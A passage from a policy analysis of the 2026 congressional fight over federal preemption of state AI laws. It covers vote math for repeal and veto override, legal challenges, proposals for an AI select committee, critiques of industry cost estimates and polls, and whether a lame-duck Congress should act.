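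Urgency is a weak reason for Democrats to accept poor terms in December if they are likely to get better ones in March. Republicans will want preemption at least as much once more state laws are in force, and they will have fewer votes to pass it. Waiting would be a mistake mainly if the delay were dangerous, or if Trump were offering something now that he would later withdraw. His June offer to support children's online safety bills in return for preemption might be an example, but House and Senate Republicans disagree about what those bills should require.

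Timing also matters for a compromise that Trump dislikes. He normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he does neither, it becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and so cannot receive his veto. A bill that reached him on or after 23 December could therefore fail if he left it unsigned until the old Congress ended, and the new Congress could not override him. This "pocket veto" is a problem for senators hoping to trade preemption for strong duties at the last minute, but it would not threaten a light-touch bill that Trump wanted to sign.

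### What repeal would take

Lee counted 260 House seats for Democrats in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026). That total could rise to 262 after Louisiana's runoffs on 12 December. It includes Minnesota's 1st district, where the Democrat led by 324 votes before a recount, according to Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026). Minnesota expects to certify that result on 8 December.

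The table uses 260 and assumes that every member votes and that each party votes together except for the defectors shown.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republican bill before 3 January | Democratic repeal after 3 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | Majority of those voting | 218 Republicans, who can lose one | 260 Democrats, who can lose 42 |
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 53 Republicans and 7 Democrats, or 52 and 8 from 15 December | 56 Democrats and 4 Republicans |
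| The president | Signature | Trump would probably sign a light-touch bill | Trump would probably veto |
| Override a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | Not needed | 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators |

If Democrats won both Louisiana seats, they would need 28 House Republicans for an override instead of 30. An override would still be harder in the Senate, because the 11 Republicans needed there would be a quarter of the party's senators, while 30 would be about a sixth of its representatives.

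Even four Republican senators might be hard to find. Three publicly welcomed the removal of preemption from the 2025 defense bill, but one of them, Marsha Blackburn, is leaving the Senate. If the other two, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson, supported repeal, it would have 58 votes. Hawley wants federal rules, and in September he and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But a senator who supports federal testing might not vote to restore state laws, and would be even less likely to vote to override a veto by a president of their own party.

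Democrats could abolish the 60-vote requirement if 51 of their 56 senators agreed. They could then send Trump a repeal bill without Republican votes, but they would still need 67 senators to override his veto, so changing the rule would have little effect on AI policy before his term ends in 2029.

In December 2020 Trump vetoed the NDAA, the must-pass annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode him, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Democrats could attach repeal of an AI preemption law to the 2027 defense bill and dare him to veto it. The 2020 override is encouraging for them but not a very close precedent, because Republicans then were voting for a defense bill they already supported and refusing to add something Trump wanted. This time they would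 have to accept a new provision that most of their party opposed.

Trump might also sign a repeal as part of a larger bargain. He will need Democratic votes to fund the government, and Democrats could ask for changes to AI law in return. But they will have many other demands, and it is hard to know how high this one would rank.

Unless Congress overrode Trump's veto of a repeal or struck a deal with him, a preemption law passed now would last at least until his term ended on 20 January 2029. It could easily last longer, because even if Democrats held the presidency, the House and 56 Senate seats, they would need four Republican votes to end debate on repeal.

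The same obstacles would work against Republicans if they failed to pass a bill by January. The state laws would stand, and Republicans would have to persuade a Congress run by Democrats to displace them. If 173 House Republicans and 44 Republican senators all voted for a bill, they would need 45 House Democrats and 16 Senate Democrats to join them, compared with none in the House and seven or eight in the Senate before January. Democratic leaders would also have to schedule a vote.

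### What could still weaken the law

A sunset clause, like the three-year limit on preemption in the June draft, would be the surest limit because it needs no later vote. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the same draft would have extended a law on sharing cybersecurity information through fiscal 2035, so its sponsors evidently did not want every part to be short-lived. A three-year block that began in December 2026 would end in December 2029, almost a year after Trump left office, and opponents could keep it from continuing just by blocking a new law. A two-year block would end while Trump could still sign an extension, but a Democratic Congress might not send him one.

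Democrats could only partly weaken a preemption law through spending bills. Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity, so they could stop the Justice Department from suing states over their AI laws. But companies could still invoke preemption themselves. If California sued a company under SB 53, the company could argue that federal law had displaced the state's rule, and the judge would have to decide the point even if the Justice Department stayed out of the case.

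Cutting funding could even backfire. If Democrats denied the Commerce Department money for the staff it needed to run the FRONTIER Act, they would weaken the federal duties but leave the block on state laws in place. To use a spending bill to give power back to the states, they would have to add a provision lifting the block and get it past the Senate and Trump.

States could also challenge the law in court. Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, so a preemption law that set federal rules for AI companies would probably survive. A moratorium that merely told states not to regulate AI would be more vulnerable because it would resemble the federal ban on states legalizing sports betting. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2018 because Congress had given orders to state legislatures instead of regulating private conduct.

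A moratorium's defenders could reply that, in the same 2018 case, the Court distinguished the betting ban from a federal law that stops states from regulating airline fares, routes and services. The Court said that law is valid because it gives airlines a right to do business free of most state rules. Congress could describe a moratorium as giving AI developers the same kind of right. The reply would probably succeed, but Republicans could avoid most of the legal risk by including real duties for the companies.

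States would have a better chance of persuading courts to narrow the law than to strike it down. Words such as "undue" and "new" in the 2026 proposals leave judges plenty of room to uphold particular state rules. But such cases can take years, and a state might hesitate to enforce a rule it could later lose in court.

### Oversight and the dispute over a select committee

Investigations are the one tool the new majority can use without Republican votes or Trump's consent. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running list of the inquiries lawmakers have promised, including into AI companies, data centers and the White House's ties with the industry. According to Lau and colleagues, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on election night that somebody would have to plant new forests for all the subpoenas.

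House Democrats' early promises concern favoritism and chip sales more than state AI laws. On 23 November, Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after Trump lobbied the board, and Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. On 3 December he announced a task force on corruption, accountability and litigation, according to *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Statement Announcing House Democratic Task Force* (Hakeem Jeffries's office, 2026).

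WilmerHale expects lawmakers to question the Pentagon about AI in war planning and the federal cybersecurity agency about its staff cuts. It also expects them to ask how the government's AI testing office has changed since the administration twice renamed it, and whether companies gave money for the White House ballroom. If Congress had given that office new duties in December, lawmakers could use hearings to check whether it was carrying them out. Hearings could embarrass officials and companies, and might win over a few Republicans, but they could not restore any state law. If an official defied a subpoena, the House could ask for a prosecution, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to bring one.

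Democrats still disagree about whether AI needs its own committee. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on 29 September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper asked Schumer and Van Hollen, during their leadership contest, to consider one, along with a "day-one plan" for regulation that would support outside testing of AI models. He also wanted the party to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a committee of both chambers, on the grounds that automated AI research is too dangerous and urgent for Congress to handle in the usual way.

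None of these committees would need Trump's approval. The House could create its own by a simple majority, but both chambers would have to agree to a joint committee. Opponents in the Senate could filibuster a resolution to create a Senate or joint committee, so Democrats might again need four Republican votes.

Supporters reasonably argue that AI now falls under too many committees for any of them to follow it well. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wants a Senate committee to hold hearings on national security and study AI's effects on workers, children, privacy, elections and the energy supply, according to a press release from his office. Existing committees already cover almost all of these subjects, which explains the resistance from incoming committee leaders.

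As a compromise, the new committee could investigate and recommend while the existing ones kept the power to write bills. Hickenlooper seemed to have this in mind when he wrote that the new committee could "complement" their work. This would ease the committee chairs' concerns, but an AI bill would still have to pass through several committees, as the FRONTIER Act must already do in the House.

Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel. Even if he and Schumer agreed to one in January, it would need members, staff and rules before it could do much, so the first AI bills of the new Congress will probably go to existing committees.

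## Are light federal rules better than state laws?

Congress could replace state AI laws with strict national duties or with almost none. Supporters of light federal rules often show that one set of rules would be simpler than fifty, then assume that those rules should require little of companies. Many of the figures both sides cite come from groups with a stake in the outcome.

### Do differing state laws cost too much?

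Supporters of preemption worry most about small companies. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that big technology companies can afford lawyers for every state, while start-ups face an "insurmountable barrier to entry". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, adds in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that start-ups can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass the cost on to customers.

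Chatbot laws do differ from state to state. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the start-up lobbying group Engine, describes a Washington State law that requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who mention self-harm. Georgia's SB 540 also covers chatbots embedded in other platforms. Another state's legislature considered making it a felony to train a chatbot in certain ways.

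Opponents reply that most state AI laws impose no specific duties on AI companies. *Patchwork or Consensus*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33 (12%), from just 12 states, put specific duties on companies that develop or deploy AI. *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, agrees that most earlier bills were harmless, but it found numerous substantive ones in January 2026, after that count ended, and called a true patchwork "perhaps even likely".

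The frontier safety laws are a poor example of the problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same computing benchmark and $500 million revenue threshold, and neither targets small developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) adds that California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard. Congress could therefore remove some duplicate paperwork by setting such a standard, without preempting the state laws.

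Colorado's original AI Act is a better example. The state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, warned when he signed it that it would create a "complex compliance regime", according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*. The state replaced the act before it took effect, which shows that states can correct their mistakes, but companies still spent two years unsure what they would have to do.

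### The $600 billion estimate and other studies

The Computer & Communications Industry Association has published by far the highest estimate of what state laws cost. The trade group lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. S&P Global (2025) reported this as the saving from a ten-year pause on state rules.

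CCIA expects $39 billion of the total to come from cheaper federal contracts. It starts with the $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on professional services over ten years. Its own research found that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, and it assumes, without offering evidence, that uniform rules would raise AI use by 20%. It multiplies the two percentages to get a 3% gain and assumes that contractors would pass the savings on to the government.

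The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It then counts 17.3% of the added output as federal revenue, based on the historical average. But CCIA compares GDP "with federal preemption" to a baseline that includes none of this growth, so it credits preemption with everything AI would add to the economy. In its text, CCIA makes the weaker claim that state laws would delay "most" of the benefits.

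Penn Wharton, CCIA's own source, forecasts a much smaller budget gain from AI as a whole than CCIA expects from removing state AI laws. It estimated that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, and cautioned that it was too early to make such projections, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

If state laws cost the country a tenth of AI's growth, CCIA's method would yield about $56 billion in revenue instead of $561 billion. Nobody has shown that a tenth is the right share either. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total saving at up to $269 billion. CCIA later lowered its figure for AI's effect on productivity, but switched to a growth forecast that produced almost three times as much revenue. Neither version measures the effect of an actual state law or subtracts the cost of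 any harm that state laws would have prevented.

A Common Sense Institute study projected that Colorado's original act would reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its output by $7 billion by 2030. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, applied that study's assumption of a 1% fall in productivity to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion. The two results are hard to reconcile because Colorado has less than 2% of the national economy, but its projected dollar loss is 13% of the national one. The Chamber also modeled every state adopting Colorado's rules, which would be a strict national standard rather than a patchwork.

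Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% of small businesses were concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local rules, and that a third said they would use less AI if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's. These answers are about what owners expect to do, and Colorado has since dropped those rules.

The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. Its representative conceded that the full economic impact of a patchwork of state laws "remains uncertain", according to S&P Global.

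*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) shows how uncertain estimates of compliance costs are. Economists working for California estimated that a business would need 120 hours, worth $6,768, to complete its first risk assessment under the state's new privacy rules. Changing its software to comply with the rules on automated decisions would cost another $21,874 to $32,810. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favors free markets, thinks these figures are too low. His own ten-year estimates for the automated-decision rules run from $18 billion to $210 billion, depending on how many businesses have to comply and what they pay for labor. He calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable".

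None of these studies measures the extra cost of following different rules in different states, which is the cost preemption would save companies. They either assume that cost or measure the cost of following a single set of rules. A start-up that sells hiring software in ten states would save a lot if the ten required different notices and almost nothing if they required the same one. Differences between state laws probably burden some small companies that sell chatbots or hiring tools, but the evidence does not show that they slow the AI industry as a whole.

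### Do state laws help China?

The argument about China is also mainly an argument for uniform rules. According to the Fortune commentary, American start-ups waste engineers' time on contradictory state rules while Chinese companies follow one national framework. OpenAI and Google made similar arguments to the federal government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes this reasoning, quotes OpenAI's warning that a patchwork of state laws risked "undermining America's leadership position" and Google's request that the federal government preempt state laws on frontier models.

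But China's rules are not light, as the Fortune commentary admits. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a government security assessment before launch, while California and New York let companies release models without prior approval. China's example may support having a single set of national rules, but it doesn't support making those rules light.

The current frontier laws also seem unlikely to slow the leading American developers much. The closest official estimate of the work involved is for a Biden-era proposal to require quarterly federal reports from companies with advanced models. Rinehart's figures imply 333 hours of work per company per year. Industry groups called the official estimate far too low, but even ten times as much work would require only about two full-time employees per company. One technology executive put the cost at up to $815,500 a year, which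 is less than 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which the heaviest duties under SB 53 begin.

Supporters of preemption have a better argument about future laws. A state could go beyond requiring reports and forbid companies to train or release certain models, which might delay them by months in a close race. So far, though, the most demanding state bills have failed while modest ones have passed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington research group that studies security policy. Congress could also block such bans without overriding the reporting laws.

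Some state rules may even help against China. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a stolen model could save a foreign rival years of work. The administration also weakened its own case by approving large sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, on the theory that China should depend on American technology. Computing power helps a Chinese developer far more directly than a safety report filed in California does.

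### Should the states act while Congress does not?

Defenders of state AI laws point mainly to how little Congress has passed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as "executive and voluntary", with binding rules coming from the states and from laws on particular industries. If Congress removed the state rules without replacing them, it would remove much of the binding law on AI. In 2025, 40 state attorneys general warned that a moratorium on state AI laws would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The document also quotes 17 Republican governors who objected.

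Republican states have been regulating too. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that states Trump won in 2024 accounted for 42% of that year's state AI bills and passed more AI laws than the other states. Conservative opponents of preemption also distrust the people who would write the national rules. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Trump gave part of that job to David Sacks, an AI investor, and that Andreessen Horowitz soon released its own proposal.

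The best argument for a national law is about representation, and it doesn't depend on any cost estimate. A company that sells one product everywhere tends to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Crenshaw and Richards complain about this, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that SB 53 "effectively establishes a national compliance standard". California's legislators therefore help decide how AI companies treat people in Texas, who can't vote for them. Congress represents both states, so it is the obvious place to make rules that affect both.

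This is a good reason to override state laws only if Congress replaces them with national rules. People in Texas gain no say over AI companies if nobody may regulate those companies. Andreessen Horowitz would let states police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, but not regulate how AI is developed. That division of labor would be sensible if Congress regulated development, but would otherwise leave a large gap in the law.

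Some Democrats and their allies have wanted a national standard for this reason. Until November, Lori Trahan supported preempting state frontier laws. In *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, Fung (2025) supported a three-year pause on state AI laws to give Congress time to write a comprehensive law, but thought ten years was too long. The paper was written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left group with close ties to Democrats.

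A pause could also make a federal law less likely. Once companies were free of state rules, they would have less reason to accept federal ones and could wait for Congress to extend the pause. A short pause reduces this danger because state laws would apply again if Congress did nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, favors letting states try new policies while they align their rules with one another. SB 53 and the RAISE Act match closely, which suggests that this can work.

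### Do frontier models need binding national duties?

Supporters of light rules can reasonably say that nobody yet knows which precautions will prevent a catastrophe. A detailed law might require methods that become outdated within a year, and developers already have strong reasons to avoid a disaster. Londono thinks a light-touch law could address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

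This is a good objection to a law that prescribes technical methods, but SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety plan. CSIS found that the state laws that passed tend to mirror what the industry already does. These laws should therefore cost careful companies little, and they stop a company from quietly dropping its precautions when a competitor gets ahead. But if the industry's usual precautions are too weak, a law that copies them will be too weak as well.

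The risks also go beyond what a state can handle. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon in one state could kill people in all of them, and federal agencies have the classified intelligence needed to judge such threats. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI urged the federal government to develop the capacity to assess powerful AI systems quickly, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. These are strong reasons for a federal role, but a federal testing program could operate alongside state laws. Congress would need to preempt a state rule only if the rule interfered with the program, for example by requiring a company to publish information that the federal government wanted kept secret.

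If the states stay involved, two governments might give a company conflicting instructions in an emergency. But if a federal regulator were understaffed or unwilling to act, the states could still enforce their own laws, a backup that voluntary promises such as the White House accord don't provide.

AI companies disagree about whether light federal rules are better than state laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument." He feared that it would stop states from acting while offering no federal plan to replace their laws. OpenAI wanted relief from state laws in 2025, but Engine reports that it later endorsed Illinois's frontier bill after opposing similar bills elsewhere. By September 2026, OpenAI was lobbying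 for mandatory national safety rules.

The heaviest duties in SB 53 fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Critics suspect that big developers support regulation because it would burden their rivals, which is a real danger in general but a weak objection to a law like this one. It is also hard to argue that binding duties would cripple the industry when some of its leaders are asking for them.

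### What the polls asked

Polls consistently find that Americans want more regulation of AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on an October survey of 2,980 people, in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. So did 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who used AI every day. In a summer survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 68% said "too little" and only 8% "too much". Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

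Poll answers about who should regulate AI depend much more on the question's wording. TechNet, a technology industry group, commissioned a *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from Morning Consult. The Institute for Family Studies ran a poll with YouGov about the 2025 defense bill. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*.

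| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national AI development policy, or 50 states "mandating their own"? | 71% national, 29% states |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Should Congress use a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence"? | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% unsure |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Should Congress leave states free to regulate, because a ban could weaken protections for children online? | 70% yes |
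| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Should the federal government or state governments "take the lead" on regulating AI? | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% unsure |

TechNet's poll had no option for people who were unsure. It then presented a series of statements, nearly all in favor of a national standard, and asked again. Support rose to 75%, the figure TechNet put at the top of its findings. TechNet also announced that 68% of voters thought states should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect a state to set.

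The other side's polls have problems too. The Institute for Family Studies mentioned a military bill in its question but no federal rules that might replace the state ones. It claimed "majorities across parties", although only 43% of Trump voters opposed the measure, with 25% in favor and the rest unsure. Common Sense Media included an argument about children in its question. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one, close to the reverse of Annenberg's result.

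Annenberg's question is the most neutral of these, and its results support the case for a national standard. Among Republicans, 47% wanted the federal government to lead and 15% wanted the states to. But the federal government can lead by setting minimum standards that states can exceed, so the result does not show support for preemption. These polls are compatible if most people want national rules but don't want Congress to cancel state protections and offer little in return. None of the polls included a question about whether people would give up state laws for strong federal ones, which is the trade that Congress has been discussing.

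### Should an outgoing majority decide?

Even a good law might be the wrong thing to pass in December 2026, after voters have chosen a new majority. Legally, the outgoing Congress keeps its full powers until its term ends, so a law it passes on 2 January is as valid as any other.

Besides the legal case, supporters of lame-duck action can point out that voters elected the outgoing members for a full term and that most senators were not on the ballot in 2026. Exit pollsters did not ask voters whether Congress should override state AI laws, so the election was hardly a verdict on that question. Democrats have also used lame-duck sessions after losing elections. In December 1980, after losing the presidency and the Senate, they helped create the Superfund program for cleaning up toxic waste. In 2010, after losing the House, they repealed the ban on openly gay people serving in the military.

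But voters are supposed to hold lawmakers to account through elections, which members who have retired or lost no longer face. Before the 1930s, an outgoing Congress could stay in office until March. The Twentieth Amendment moved the date to January, largely to shorten the time in which defeated members could legislate.

Preemption would also be unusually hard for the new Democratic Congress to undo, because Trump could veto a repeal. A Republican majority that voters had just removed could therefore settle the question for at least two years. Republicans faced much the same obstacle in 2011, when Barack Obama could veto their attempts to reverse what Democrats had just done. That precedent does not justify Republicans doing the same, but Democrats can hardly claim that the practice is new.

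How Congress passed the law would matter more than the date. A separate bill would need the votes of at least seven Democratic senators, most of whom would still be in office in January and would have to defend their choice. The repeal of the military ban had similar cross-party support, from eight Republican senators. A provision that negotiators added in private to the must-pass defense bill would have a much weaker claim to consent. Even Fung, who wanted a pause on state laws, thought Congress should pass it through its regular procedures. Ted Cruz similarly complained of haste when he blocked a Democratic AI bill in September.
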